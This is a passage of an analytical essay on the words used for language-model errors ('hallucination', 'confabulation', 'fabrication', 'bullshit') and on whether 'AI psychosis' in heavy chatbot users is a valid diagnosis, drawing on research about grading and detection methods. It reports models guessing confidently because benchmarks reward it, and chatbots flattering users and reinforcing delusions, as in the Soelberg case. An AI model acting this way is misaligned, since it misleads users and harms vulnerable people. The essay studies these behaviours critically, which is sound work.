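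Small changes in grading can reverse the result. The two OpenAI models from 2025 scored 24% and 22% on SimpleQA, but the second would have ranked higher if the test had deducted 0.05 points per error. With a deduction of 3 points per error, they would have averaged about −2.0 and −0.6 points per question, both worse than the zero they would have scored by answering none of the questions.

In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues also tested whether grading could discourage developers from adopting a remedy. They gave four leading models of late 2025 a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds that its answers disagree. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 under scoring that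 deducted one point per error.

Under the usual grading, a model does best by guessing confidently when it doesn't know the answer, and a model that admits ignorance scores worse. The image of a symptom therefore fits poorly. A symptom is a sign that something has gone wrong in the patient, and a doctor looks for the cause there, but here part of what may need correcting is the test.

But incentives are only part of the explanation. In its summary of the research, OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", since the errors begin in the first stage of training. When the researchers told the four models how they would grade errors and abstentions, with the equivalent of 3 or 9 points deducted per error, all four still answered too often. Without the safeguard, each scored below zero. Telling models the grading rules is evidently not enough to correct this when developers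 have trained and selected them under the old ones.

Some errors have little to do with guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The letters are in the question, but the model receives text in chunks of several letters and handles single letters badly. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spells the word out first and gets it right. V3's error looks more like an inability to count letters than a guess, so critics of the word "hallucination" shouldn't claim that every false output is a rewarded bluff.

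Psychiatry offers a more serious objection to the exception argument. On one influential theory, which de Boer and colleagues draw on, the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects the prediction against the senses. Hallucinations occur when the prediction outweighs the sensory evidence. If this is right, people's true and false perceptions also come from the same process. Von Csefalvay himself allows that some hallucinations are only an excess of the brain's normal gap-filling. In that case, the machine does not differ from the patient merely because the same process produces its true and false outputs.

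The objection works against the simplest version of the argument, but patients and language models still differ. On the same theory, something has upset the patient's balance between prediction and evidence. Drugs that block dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, can reduce the voices. The nearest equivalent in a language model is probably "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choices are. De Boer and colleagues make that comparison but stress that it is loose. Turning the temperature far up might fairly be said to cause an episode. But at the same setting, a chatbot can give Einstein's birthday correctly and a stranger's wrongly within the same minute. The difference between the two cases is how often the training text mentioned each person.

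Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries some information about whether its answer is accurate, so its internal states may differ between right and wrong answers. But it would be odd to call a state disturbed rather than healthy because it contains a usable warning. The finding suggests that models could often abstain when they should, but that training has not made them do so reliably.

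The exception argument can also be taken too far. Von Csefalvay calls false outputs a necessary feature of the architecture, but Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. Their extreme example is a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would have little use. They also report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models.

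With those limits, this is the best of the four arguments, because the mistake it corrects has practical consequences. Someone who thinks of hallucinations as episodes may trust a chatbot because it has been right all morning, or expect a false answer to sound strange. The subject of the question is a better guide, since a chatbot is more likely to be right about something that many sources repeat than about a detail that few people ever wrote down.

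### Responsibility

The last complaint is that if "hallucination" makes a false output look like a symptom, which a patient doesn't choose, it takes attention away from developers' choices about how to train a model, which tests to optimize for and when to release it. Von Csefalvay draws a comparison with the M'Naghten rule in criminal law, which excuses defendants whose "defect of reason" kept them from knowing what they were doing or that it was wrong. People ordinarily think illness breaks the chain of responsibility, and calling an AI error pathological encourages them to see the error that way too.

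LaCroix and colleagues put the complaint in a wider theory. Most words have several related meanings, which is usually harmless, and they call this "innocent polysemy". It becomes "strategic" when the ambiguity benefits the speaker, whether or not the speaker planned it. They coin "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while still being able to fall back on the technical one when someone objects.

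One of their examples for "hallucination" is a headline reporting that the head of Anthropic claims AI models "hallucinate less than humans". The comparison sounds impressive because it puts models and people on one scale. If a psychiatrist objected that people and models do different things, the speaker could reply that the word only means a statistical error. That would make the claim safer but much less interesting, since it's not clear what "hallucinate" would then mean for humans.

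The theory fits "reasoning" and "agent", which LaCroix and colleagues also discuss, better than it fits "hallucination". Those two words flatter the product directly, while "hallucination" names a fault that a company would presumably prefer nobody needed a word for. The benefit of "hallucination" must come either from implying that the product has a mind or from excusing the fault. The paper also describes researchers as able to retreat to the technical meaning, but does not show that they do.

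The argument that "hallucination" excuses developers also has a gap. Illness excuses the patient, but not whoever made the patient ill. If the chatbot is like a miner with a cough caused by the mine, the developer could just as easily be like the mine's owner. The word protects the developer only if readers don't ask what caused the machine's errors, and finding out whether they ask requires experiments on blame rather than philosophy.

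The word's history suggests that people who use it can also criticize a system's design. LaCroix and colleagues trace its use in text processing to 1982, three years before the fingerprint thesis at Caltech. Researchers then used "hallucinations" for complete misreadings of a text that a program produced without any sign that they were wrong. They treated these misreadings as a limitation of the system and concluded that "it would probably be better if the system produced no analysis at all". That was a criticism of the design, and Kalai and colleagues proposed the same remedy more than 40 years later.

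Kalai and colleagues are a counterexample, since they use "hallucination" throughout and still trace the errors to training objectives and to how people grade models. They even apply a medical word to the graders, describing an "epidemic" of penalizing uncertainty. But their account spreads responsibility widely. If the fault lies with tests that the whole industry uses, no single company bears much of the blame. Yet a company can accept a slightly lower score in exchange for far fewer errors, as OpenAI did with the more cautious of its two models. An explanation based on incentives can therefore also understate a developer's responsibility, even without psychiatric language.

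The responsibility argument therefore identifies a real risk but doesn't show that the word causes it. LaCroix and colleagues would reply that intentions don't matter because, on their view, people who keep using a word are responsible for the misunderstandings they can foresee, even if they add scare quotes or a footnote. By this standard, even the remark by Kalai and colleagues that the error differs from human perception would not be enough.

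LaCroix and colleagues concede that sciences normally begin with everyday words and make them precise later, and they quote another scholar's view that such terms do no harm while specialists are talking among themselves. The words cause problems when they reach people who don't know the technical meaning. LaCroix and colleagues also hold researchers responsible only for consequences that are serious and avoidable. A misunderstanding is avoidable only if some other word would cause less of it, so their case against "hallucination" depends partly on how good the alternatives are.

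## Confabulation, fabrication and other proposed replacements

Critics of "hallucination" have suggested about a dozen replacements, most of which fix one problem with the word but keep or add another. A good replacement would fit the way a language model produces false output, without implying that the model has a mind or an intention and without borrowing from illness. Ideally, it would also name something researchers can measure, so that different laboratories could use it in the same way even if its everyday meaning were vague. None of the main candidates does well on all four criteria.

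| Word | Fits the mechanism? | Implies a mind or intention? | Borrows from illness? | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Partly: plausible text fills a gap | Yes, a speaker who believes the account | Yes, though healthy people do it too | Yes, but by conflicting tests |
| Fabrication | Well for invented references, badly for repeated misconceptions | Often, an intent to deceive | No | Partly: anyone can check whether a cited work exists |
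| Bullshit | Fairly well, but for true output as well as false | Disputed | No | Not easily |
| Non sequitur, hasty generalization | Rarely | Yes, someone who reasons | No | Only if the output contains an argument |
| AI misinformation | Doesn't describe it | Not by itself | No | Yes, by fact-checking |
| Irregularity | Doesn't describe it | Not much | No | No established test |
| False or incorrect output | Doesn't describe it | No | No | Yes, against the facts |

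### Confabulation

"Confabulation" has the most support. Smith and colleagues start their case for it from the model's lack of senses, and they list only two drawbacks, that fewer people know the word and that it is less evocative. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also favors it, as do Wiest and Turnbull in the medical journal *NEJM AI*, and the US standards agency NIST has adopted it. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) quote a writer for the technology site *Ars Technica* who called it "similarly imperfect" but still better than "hallucination", because it describes filling gaps with something plausible.

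Chatbot errors resemble patients' confabulation in some respects. *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, a 2023 post on a University of Nevada, Las Vegas faculty site, notes that patients may confabulate when asked for a specific fact, or spontaneously while talking. A chatbot may likewise invent a reference when asked for one, or add a false detail that nobody asked for. Henry, the patient who explained his four children by saying they were adopted, built a second falsehood on the first. Language models do this too, a pattern described as "snowballing" in research that Kim and colleagues cite.

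Smith and colleagues' further claim that "confabulation" doesn't imply consciousness is harder to accept. Their own definition describes details that, "while incorrect, are not recognized as such", and most definitions add that the speaker doesn't intend to deceive. These descriptions are informative about Henry because he could have noticed the mistake or lied, but they add little about a language model if it can do neither.

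Definitions of "confabulation" can easily reintroduce the idea of intention. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, define human confabulation as producing false memories without intending to deceive. But they define a language model's confabulation as a confident but misleading output "generated with the intention of accurately fulfilling the user's prompt". This second definition attributes an intention to be accurate to the model, while the first only rules out an intention to deceive.

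Berberette and colleagues borrow five more terms from psychology, some of which fit AI failures only loosely. One is the "recency effect", people's tendency to give more weight to what they encountered last. In March 2023 GPT-4 correctly answered that 17077 is prime, but in June it answered that it isn't. Berberette and colleagues suggest that this could be a recency effect, though they acknowledge that they are speculating. An ordinary change to the software would explain the different answers at least as well.

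Pantsar and Fabry reject "confabulation" altogether. They point out that specialists disagree about its meaning, so the comparison explains one unclear thing in terms of another. The word is clear in its narrowest sense, in which a person seems to remember an event from their own past that never happened, but that sense doesn't apply to a chatbot because it has no personal past.

I'd be wary of their first objection, because it would rule out too much.

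One of their own examples of a metaphor that works is the mind as a machine. People understand "I'm a little rusty today" without an agreed theory of machines, so a comparison can be useful to the public even when specialists disagree about it. A more practical problem is that few people know the word "confabulation". Readers who learn its AI meaning from an article could have learned any other word as easily, and those who look it up will find it associated with brain damage.

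Confabulation, like hallucination, is a symptom. The Las Vegas post recommends "confabulation" partly to avoid stigmatizing people who hallucinate, but it also lists harmful alcohol use and neurocognitive disorders among the causes of confabulation, so the new word may only move the comparison to a different group of patients. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) partly defend the word in *Confabulation* by arguing that ordinary remembering in healthy people also involves some confabulation. But healthy people also hallucinate, for example after a bereavement, so the two words differ only in degree.

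Sui and colleagues like the word "confabulation" for a more unusual reason. They think some false output is valuable. They define confabulation as an impulse to turn the available information into a self-consistent story, even if it means making up details. People use stories to make sense of things, and a model that tells them may be more coherent. To test this, the researchers trained a program on Reddit posts to score how much a text resembles a story, from 0 to 1. They then scored replies from three collections of conversations in which false replies were already labeled. On average, the false replies scored higher than the others in all three.

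This is weak evidence about language models. The largest gap, 0.62 against 0.52, was in a collection of replies that people had written. In the collection where ChatGPT wrote the false replies, the gap was only 0.655 against 0.638. The results may reflect how people embellish more than how models do.

### Fabrication and bullshit

"Fabrication", which about 40% of respondents preferred in the survey by Venkit and colleagues, has no link to illness and works well for invented references. Berberette and colleagues asked Llama 2, a model from Meta, to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and then to cite a source. It cited and summarized a paper that didn't exist. The researchers call this "source amnesia", but a person with source amnesia has forgotten where a real memory came from. "Fabrication" is more accurate here, and anyone can check for it by looking up the paper.

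"Fabrication" fits other errors less well. A chatbot that repeats a common misconception from its training text hasn't made anything up. The word also suggests dishonesty, and in science it refers to a kind of misconduct. Sui and colleagues prefer "confabulation" partly because it signals a lack of malicious intent.

"Bullshit" is a serious proposal, based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of the word as a technical term for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. A 2023 *Undark* article applied Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT, and the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater developed it the next year in a paper called "ChatGPT is bullshit". According to Times Higher Education, the paper had been read more than 400,000 times by mid-2024.

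Hicks and colleagues distinguish *hard* bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, from *soft* bullshit, which isn't. They conclude that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. They also think it may produce the hard kind, because its task is to make readers think that a being with beliefs and intentions wrote the text.

Pantsar and Fabry reply that describing a program as if it had intentions doesn't mean it has any. They add that no evidence shows OpenAI designed ChatGPT to deceive people in this way, and that the developers' intentions are a separate subject. These are good objections to the claim that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. They also argue that even soft bullshit presupposes an agenda, but this objection seems weaker, since a program with no agenda can't intend to mislead anyone about it.

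The main attraction of "bullshit" is that it covers true and false output alike, so it doesn't make errors look like exceptions. But this also makes it a poor replacement for "hallucination". If a chatbot gets Einstein's birthday right and a stranger's wrong, "bullshit" describes both answers, and people still need a word for the wrong one.

A model's indifference to truth may also be a matter of degree. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) counts a model as bullshitting if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Fisher argues that models can do this but can also avoid it with appropriate guardrails. By this standard, the more cautious of OpenAI's two 2025 models was presumably bullshitting less than the other. In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge objects to blanket moral judgments and asks for memorable concepts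 that pick out specific kinds of bad output or use. Such concepts would be more helpful to users, who need to know which answers to check.

### Logic, misinformation and irregularities

Some other proposals come from logic. A non sequitur is a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, and a hasty generalization is a general claim based on too few cases. Both terms describe a fault in the text itself, so a reader can check for it without a theory of how the model works. But most false output isn't an argument. A chatbot that wrongly gives a stranger's birthday as March 3 has offered no premises, so the date isn't a non sequitur. "Hasty generalization" fits slightly better, since the model has extended a pattern from other people to this one. The pattern is correct, though, because the stranger does have a birthday, and the error is only in the date.

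"AI misinformation" avoids the language of both illness and logic by describing the output as a reader receives it, as false information from an AI system. But people also use "misinformation" for falsehoods spread deliberately. A chatbot's invented court case and a political campaign's fake news site would then both be called misinformation, although the first problem calls for better training or checking and the second for action against the people responsible.

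In *‘AI lost the prompt!’*, Ariso and Bannister (2025) argue that most proposals overlook a distinction they take from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, between errors and *irregularities*. An error is wrong but makes sense to the user, while an irregularity is incomprehensible because it violates a certainty that people must take for granted to talk meaningfully at all. Presumably, a wrong date for a battle would be an error, and a statement that a woman was born two years after her daughter would be an irregularity.

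This distinction could help someone studying how users react to a chatbot, but "irregularity" can't replace "hallucination" by itself. Ariso and Bannister don't claim that it can, and they want any new vocabulary to cover errors too. They count both the made-up judgment and the wrong birthday as errors. These are arguably more dangerous than irregularities because they make perfect sense, and readers are unlikely to rely on statements they can't understand.

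Pantsar and Fabry would rather not use a metaphor at all. They note that critics replaced "hallucination" with "confabulation" and then "confabulation" with "bullshit", each time finding fault with how the previous term compared the program to a human mind. They ask what anyone would lose by calling the output "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". They accept that these words are unexciting, but users have to catch some of the mistakes themselves, and a misleading picture of the program makes that harder.

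The plain word "wrong" doesn't convey that the text is fluent and confident, which is why people believe it. It also doesn't cover a summary that is true but unfaithful to its source, like the one with the correct Ebola date, so writers would need a second word, such as "unsupported". These problems are minor, since a writer can add an adjective. A larger problem is that "wrong" doesn't distinguish guesses that are only sometimes wrong from a mistake that the model repeats every time, and these may need different remedies.

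### Two tests for confabulation

Researchers can separate such errors with an *operational definition*, which defines a term by a procedure and its result. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. By "arbitrary" they mean that the answer changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices. To measure this, they calculate the *semantic entropy* of the model's answers, which is a measure of how much their meanings vary. The simplest version has three steps:

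1. Ask the model the same question several times. The main experiments used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same reply to a question about France's capital. Another language model makes these judgments.
3. Calculate H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the answers in each group and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups.

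One of their examples is the cancer drug sotorasib, which targets a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. A model asked for the target sometimes gives this answer and sometimes gives G12D, a different mutation. Suppose that six of ten answers are G12C and four are G12D. Then

H = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.31 + 0.37 ≈ 0.67

Now suppose that all ten answers are G12D. They form one group, so p = 1 and H = 0, because ln 1 = 0. If all ten answers had different meanings, H would reach its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30. By this definition, the four wrong answers in the first case are confabulations, but the ten identical wrong answers in the second case are not.

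The formula doesn't use the correct answer. Ten identical right answers also give H = 0, so a low score shows that the model is consistent but not whether it is correct. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude consistent errors that a model has learned from bad data, as well as systematic failures of reasoning, because they think these have different causes and need different treatment.

The method works fairly well within its limits. The researchers tested it on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy rated the wrong one as less certain about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simpler measure that treats different phrasings as different answers did so 69% of the time. The 79% figure covers all errors, including consistent ones that the method can't detect,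 so it probably understates how well the method detects arbitrary ones.

The grouping step can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both are correct, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for confident errors that persist through every rewording of the question. If some rewording corrects the error, they call it a "semantic illusion". Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford co-wrote both papers, so the definitions don't differ simply because two groups were unaware of each other's work.

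The definitions agree in some cases and conflict in others. In this comparison, each pattern of answers stays the same when the researchers reword the question:

| Pattern of answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | The wrong answers are confabulations | Semantic illusion, if the first answer was wrong |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
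| The same wrong answer each time | Not confabulation | Confabulation |
| Different wrong answers, with one expression of doubt | Probably confabulation | Expressed uncertainty, not a hallucination |

Both groups connect confabulation with missing knowledge, but they look for different signs of it. Farquhar and colleagues take a model that alternates between G12C and G12D to be guessing, so it probably lacks the knowledge. If a model answers correctly under at least one wording of the question, Kim and colleagues conclude that it has the knowledge but has failed to use it reliably.

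The second inference is risky when a question has few plausible answers. Suppose a model guesses at random between two mutations, one of them correct, and each guess is independent. It would miss ten times in a row with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the test would almost certainly classify its error as a semantic illusion. A model guessing a birthday at random would miss ten times in a row about 97% of the time, and the test would usually classify that error as confabulation. Both models are guessing, but the labels differ because there are more dates than mutations to choose from.

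Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this may matter. For the typical question in their semantic-illusion group, one model answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and the other 13%. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, even though the researchers checked that the rewordings contained no hints.

The choice of instructions matters even more. When Kim and colleagues used only instructions that asked for an answer, 36% of the questions that the models first got wrong counted as confabulations. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, the share fell to 4%, and nearly all the difference went into the category of expressed uncertainty. This is encouraging, because it suggests that models can often admit ignorance when invited to. But a reported rate of confabulation is hard to interpret without knowing the instructions.

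Still, their distinction helps predict which remedies will work. Under the answer-only instructions, uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations they detected. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. Rewording a question is therefore worth trying before paying for a system that looks things up.

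Farquhar and colleagues report a good way to detect confabulations, while Kim and colleagues report that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the confabulations on average when the instructions invited doubt. These findings don't conflict, because they are largely about different errors, but the shared name could easily mislead someone who reads both papers. For example, a hospital that bought a "confabulation detector" based on Farquhar and colleagues' method might wrongly expect it to catch a chatbot that gives the same wrong dose every time.

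The clinical meaning of "confabulation" can't settle which definition is better, because a patient's false account could vary from day to day or stay the same. Replacing "hallucination" with another clinical word has therefore reproduced the old problem of rival definitions. Both new definitions are precise because of their tests, and neither test depends on psychiatry. If researchers called the two kinds "unstable errors" and "persistent errors", the hospital would know which kind its detector was supposed to catch.

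## What "AI psychosis" names, and whether it is psychosis

"AI psychosis" usually describes a chatbot's users rather than its output, so a psychiatrist can examine them and check whether they have psychosis. Most psychiatrists who have written about the reported cases accept that some people became seriously ill while using chatbots heavily. They disagree about whether those people had psychosis or something narrower, and about how much the chatbots contributed.

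### From warning to slang

In 2023 Søren Østergaard, who objected that same year to calling false output "hallucinations", suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) summarizes his two reasons: conversations with a chatbot seem realistic, and users don't fully understand the complex technology, which leaves room for paranoia. This was a hypothesis, made before the term "AI psychosis" appeared and about two years before the first published clinical case.

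Nobody knows who coined "AI psychosis". Lehrer's *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* dates the first uses to 2025, when lawsuits over users' suicides coincided with public complaints about how much OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered people. That May, *Rolling Stone* ran a story about people losing relatives to "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies", and *The New York Times* followed in June. In August, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described on social media a dozen people who went to hospital after "losing touch with reality because of AI". His post now appears in the Association of Health Care Journalists' glossary entry *AI Psychosis*. By late September the phrase was common enough that O'Toole (2025), in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, reported it to the American Dialect Society's mailing list as a recent term.

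The term soon acquired looser meanings. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, warn that it could become slang for ordinary heavy use of chatbots or for their everyday errors. Lehrer attended an "AI Psychosis Summit" in spring 2026, hoping to learn about the condition. An obscene deepfake video was playing at the entrance.

Using "AI psychosis" as slang for program errors is an easy mistake because the phrase is ambiguous. In "adolescent psychosis" the first word identifies who is ill, but in "postpartum psychosis" it identifies what came before the illness. "AI psychosis" follows the second pattern. "AI hallucination", which most readers met earlier, follows the first, so they could reasonably take "AI psychosis" to mean a worse breakdown of the same machine. Some researchers also compare machines with psychiatric patients, as de Boer and colleagues did when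 they asked whether ChatGPT needs a psychiatrist. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) separate the two meanings in the opening paragraph of *AI psychosis is not a new threat*.

### Delusions without the rest

James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told *WIRED* in September 2025 that "AI psychosis is a misnomer". In the passage O'Toole reproduces, MacCabe pointed out that the case reports are almost entirely about delusions. MacCabe saw no evidence that chatbots affect the other features of psychosis, and suggested the term "AI delusional disorder" instead.

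Au Yeung and colleagues went through the symptoms one at a time and found much the same:

- **Hallucinations** are rare in the reports. Some users sense a "voice" or an intention in the text on the screen, which is closer to an interpretation than a perception. A few reports describe real hallucinations in people who were using chatbots more and more and sleeping little.
- **Disorganized thinking** is not prominent. Some users write long, rambling texts with the chatbot, but they are following a story that the two have built together.
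- **Disorganized behavior** in the usual sense, with no apparent purpose, is also uncommon. Users neglect sleep and work, but they do so to keep talking to the chatbot.
- **Negative symptoms** such as loss of interest in company don't quite fit either. Users may withdraw from other people while remaining intensely sociable with the chatbot.

They found a similar contrast with delusions of control. Patients with these delusions feel that an outside force has taken over their thoughts or movements, whereas the chatbot users in the reports hand over their decisions willingly.

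This comparison relies on news stories and a few case reports, and some of the patterns are the researchers' own clinical impressions. A reporter can describe a strange belief after one interview with the family, but recognizing disordered thought takes training, so the press could be missing other symptoms.

Even if the pattern is real, "misnomer" is too strong a conclusion to draw from MacCabe's argument. The DSM-5 requires an abnormality in only one of its five areas for a psychotic disorder, and it lists delusional disorder in the same chapter as schizophrenia. So a person with only delusions can have a psychotic disorder, and describing that person's condition as "psychosis" would be vague but not false. "AI delusional disorder" may also be too specific, because the diagnosis requires delusions lasting at least a month. Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the reported cases are closer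 to acute and transient psychotic disorder, which begins suddenly and clears up within weeks or even days.

"Psychosis" is the wrong word for people who have no delusion. A man who loves his chatbot and knows that it is a program may be lonely or unwise, but he hasn't lost contact with reality. Nielsen and Osler add that such attachments are predictable when companies design products to win affection, and they compare the attachments to grief over a film character.

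### One label for several illnesses

Nielsen and Osler's main objection is that the label groups people by what their delusions are about. They draw on the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the *form* of an experience, such as memory or hallucination, and its *content*. A person can remember, imagine or hallucinate a white mouse, so a doctor learns very little from knowing that the experience was of a mouse. Similarly, a patient who is sure that the neighbors are spying could have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, which call for different treatment. These would still be different illnesses if the delusion were about a chatbot.

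Some definitions have made the group larger still. In 2025, Au Yeung and other colleagues defined AI psychosis as the onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of AI. As Nielsen and Osler point out, this would include someone with an anxiety disorder whose insomnia got worse, although that person may fully understand the problem. In 2026, Au Yeung and colleagues limited the definition to psychotic symptoms, which is a clear improvement, but they note that people outside medicine already use the label for mania without psychosis and for emotional dependence on a chatbot.

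John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, thinks this vagueness hurts the people whom chatbots may really have made ill. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, he complains that any case involving AI gets the label, so these people's stories get "drowned out by other things".

One reply is that the label was never meant to be a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use it only as a description, to discuss how chatbots might start, strengthen or reshape psychotic experiences. This seems reasonable for some purposes. An engineer who wants to know which conversations went badly can learn from a mixed group of cases without knowing which users had bipolar disorder, but a doctor choosing a drug needs to know whether the patient has it.

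### What "induced" claims

The term "AI-induced psychosis" could solve this problem by grouping people by what made them ill, but nobody has shown that chatbots were the cause. Nielsen and Osler quote a 2025 paper by Morrin and colleagues that treats it as an open question whether a chatbot can cause lasting psychosis in someone with no history of it and no major risk factors. The cases that reach the public are also a biased sample, because dramatic stories attract journalists. Au Yeung and colleagues note that researchers lack figures on the many people who talk to chatbots for hours and come to no harm.

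Individual cases rarely show whether a chatbot caused the psychosis. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot encouraged the belief, but she had also been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants. She later relapsed when she returned to the chatbot, but she had stopped her antipsychotic medication first, so the relapse isn't good evidence that the chatbot was responsible. The patient in *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) had a concurrent substance-induced psychosis.

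Sakata's own view is more cautious than the August post. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, Sakata says AI "isn't causing psychosis" but is speeding it up and making it more severe. Many of the dozen patients already had risk factors, including mental illness, drug use, pregnancy and infection.

Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, we would expect many more cases, given how many people use them. This is a good argument against a large effect but not against a small one, since a drug can harm one user in 100,000 without most of its users noticing.

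Nielsen and Osler also compare "AI-induced psychosis" to "job loss psychosis", which they consider a caricature because mental illness rarely has a single cause. However, psychiatrists recognize substance-induced psychosis, and Nielsen and Osler themselves say that it seems to require some predisposition as well as the drug. So a diagnosis can name a cause that doesn't act alone. The problem with "AI-induced" is that there isn't yet enough evidence for it.

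### An old pattern with one difference

People have had delusions about machines for as long as psychiatrists have kept detailed records. Nielsen and Osler cite James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him and whose doctor published an account of the case in 1810. In 1885 another psychiatrist described a patient who felt tormented by people using a machine to put disturbing images into his head. Later patients believed they were receiving messages from the radio and television. Around 2004 psychiatrists debated whether the experience of being a webcam was a new kind of psychosis, though they had already been warned that it might be "old wine in new bottles".

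Carlbring and Andersson describe AI psychosis as a contemporary presentation of familiar illness, since people make delusions out of whatever their culture supplies, which now includes chatbots. If this account were complete, the term "AI psychosis" would be no more useful than "television psychosis" would be for delusions about television.

But Torous says that a doctor can convincingly tell a patient that the TV isn't talking to them, whereas a chatbot really does talk. Carlbring and Andersson also accept this difference, and think interactivity may change the risk even if the illness is old. Augustin and colleagues propose, as a working hypothesis, a shift from delusions *about* technology to delusions that a person builds *with* it.

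One of their examples is Stein-Erik Soelberg, the former executive who killed his mother. He asked ChatGPT to check a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages, and it reportedly found references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Matthews had to work out for himself what the air loom was doing, whereas ChatGPT supplied Soelberg with new details on request and tended to agree with him, so it was unlikely to object.

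The historical argument is therefore stronger against the claim that "AI psychosis" is a new illness than against the claim that AI poses a new risk. Smokers and non-smokers can get the same lung cancer, but doctors still need to know whether a patient smokes.

### Rival names

Several researchers compare the exchange between user and chatbot to folie à deux, a French term for a psychosis that two people share. In the classic form, a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close who was not psychotic before. Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues call the chatbot version a "technological folie à deux". They simulated conversations in which an agreeable chatbot and a paranoid user made each other's messages more paranoid, and the result resembled folie à deux. Hudon and Stip write of a "digital folie à deux", and Sakata makes the same comparison.

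Nielsen and Osler object that the name treats the chatbot as the psychotic partner, which is an odd thing to say about a program. They also note that the two main diagnostic manuals have dropped folie à deux as a separate diagnosis. The roles also often seem reversed. If the user already had the delusion, the user passed it to the chatbot, which then returned it in more detail. Hudon and Stip partly avoid these difficulties by describing the AI as a passive partner that reinforces the belief.

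| Name | What it changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI delusional disorder | Limits the label to delusions | Suggests a lasting disorder, when some episodes may be short |
| AI-induced psychosis | Adds a cause | Nobody has established the cause |
| AI-associated psychosis | Leaves the cause open | Still vague when the only symptom is a delusion |
| AI-associated delusions | Leaves out the other symptoms | Doesn't cover mania or other harm |
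| LLM-associated psychological destabilisation | Covers everything from mild shifts in thinking to severe illness | Says little about how ill a person is |
| Technological folie à deux | Describes the exchange | Makes the program sound like a second patient |

Augustin and colleagues define AI-associated delusions as false beliefs that a person and a chatbot actively construct together. Although the name is cautious, this definition includes a claim about cause, so a clinician has to know what the chatbot contributed before using the term. The broader sense of the phrase avoids this problem because it leaves the cause open.

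### A shorthand or a diagnosis

The case for keeping the term "AI psychosis" is mostly practical. People recognize it, and a clumsy phrase like "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation" would not have received wide news coverage. Sakata used blunt words in public while believing that the patients' illnesses had several causes, and many clinicians probably use the label with the same understanding.

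Nielsen and Osler object to the term but see a political use for it. Companies have released persuasive chatbots with little regulation, and an alarming name draws attention to the companies' choices about tone, memory and personality. But their main example is not very encouraging. After a public outcry about flattery, OpenAI made its GPT-5 model less agreeable. Many users complained that it was cold, and within weeks the company made it friendlier again.

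Au Yeung and colleagues asked in August 2026 whether the condition should go further and become a distinct clinical entity. They see several advantages:

- Doctors who know the name may think to ask a newly psychotic patient about chatbots. They compare this to gaming disorder, which drew attention to harmful gaming after it entered the manuals.
- Researchers could agree on criteria and count cases in the same way.
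- Patients might find it easier to persuade doctors and insurers that the problem is real.
- Developers and regulators would have a harm that they were expected to prevent.

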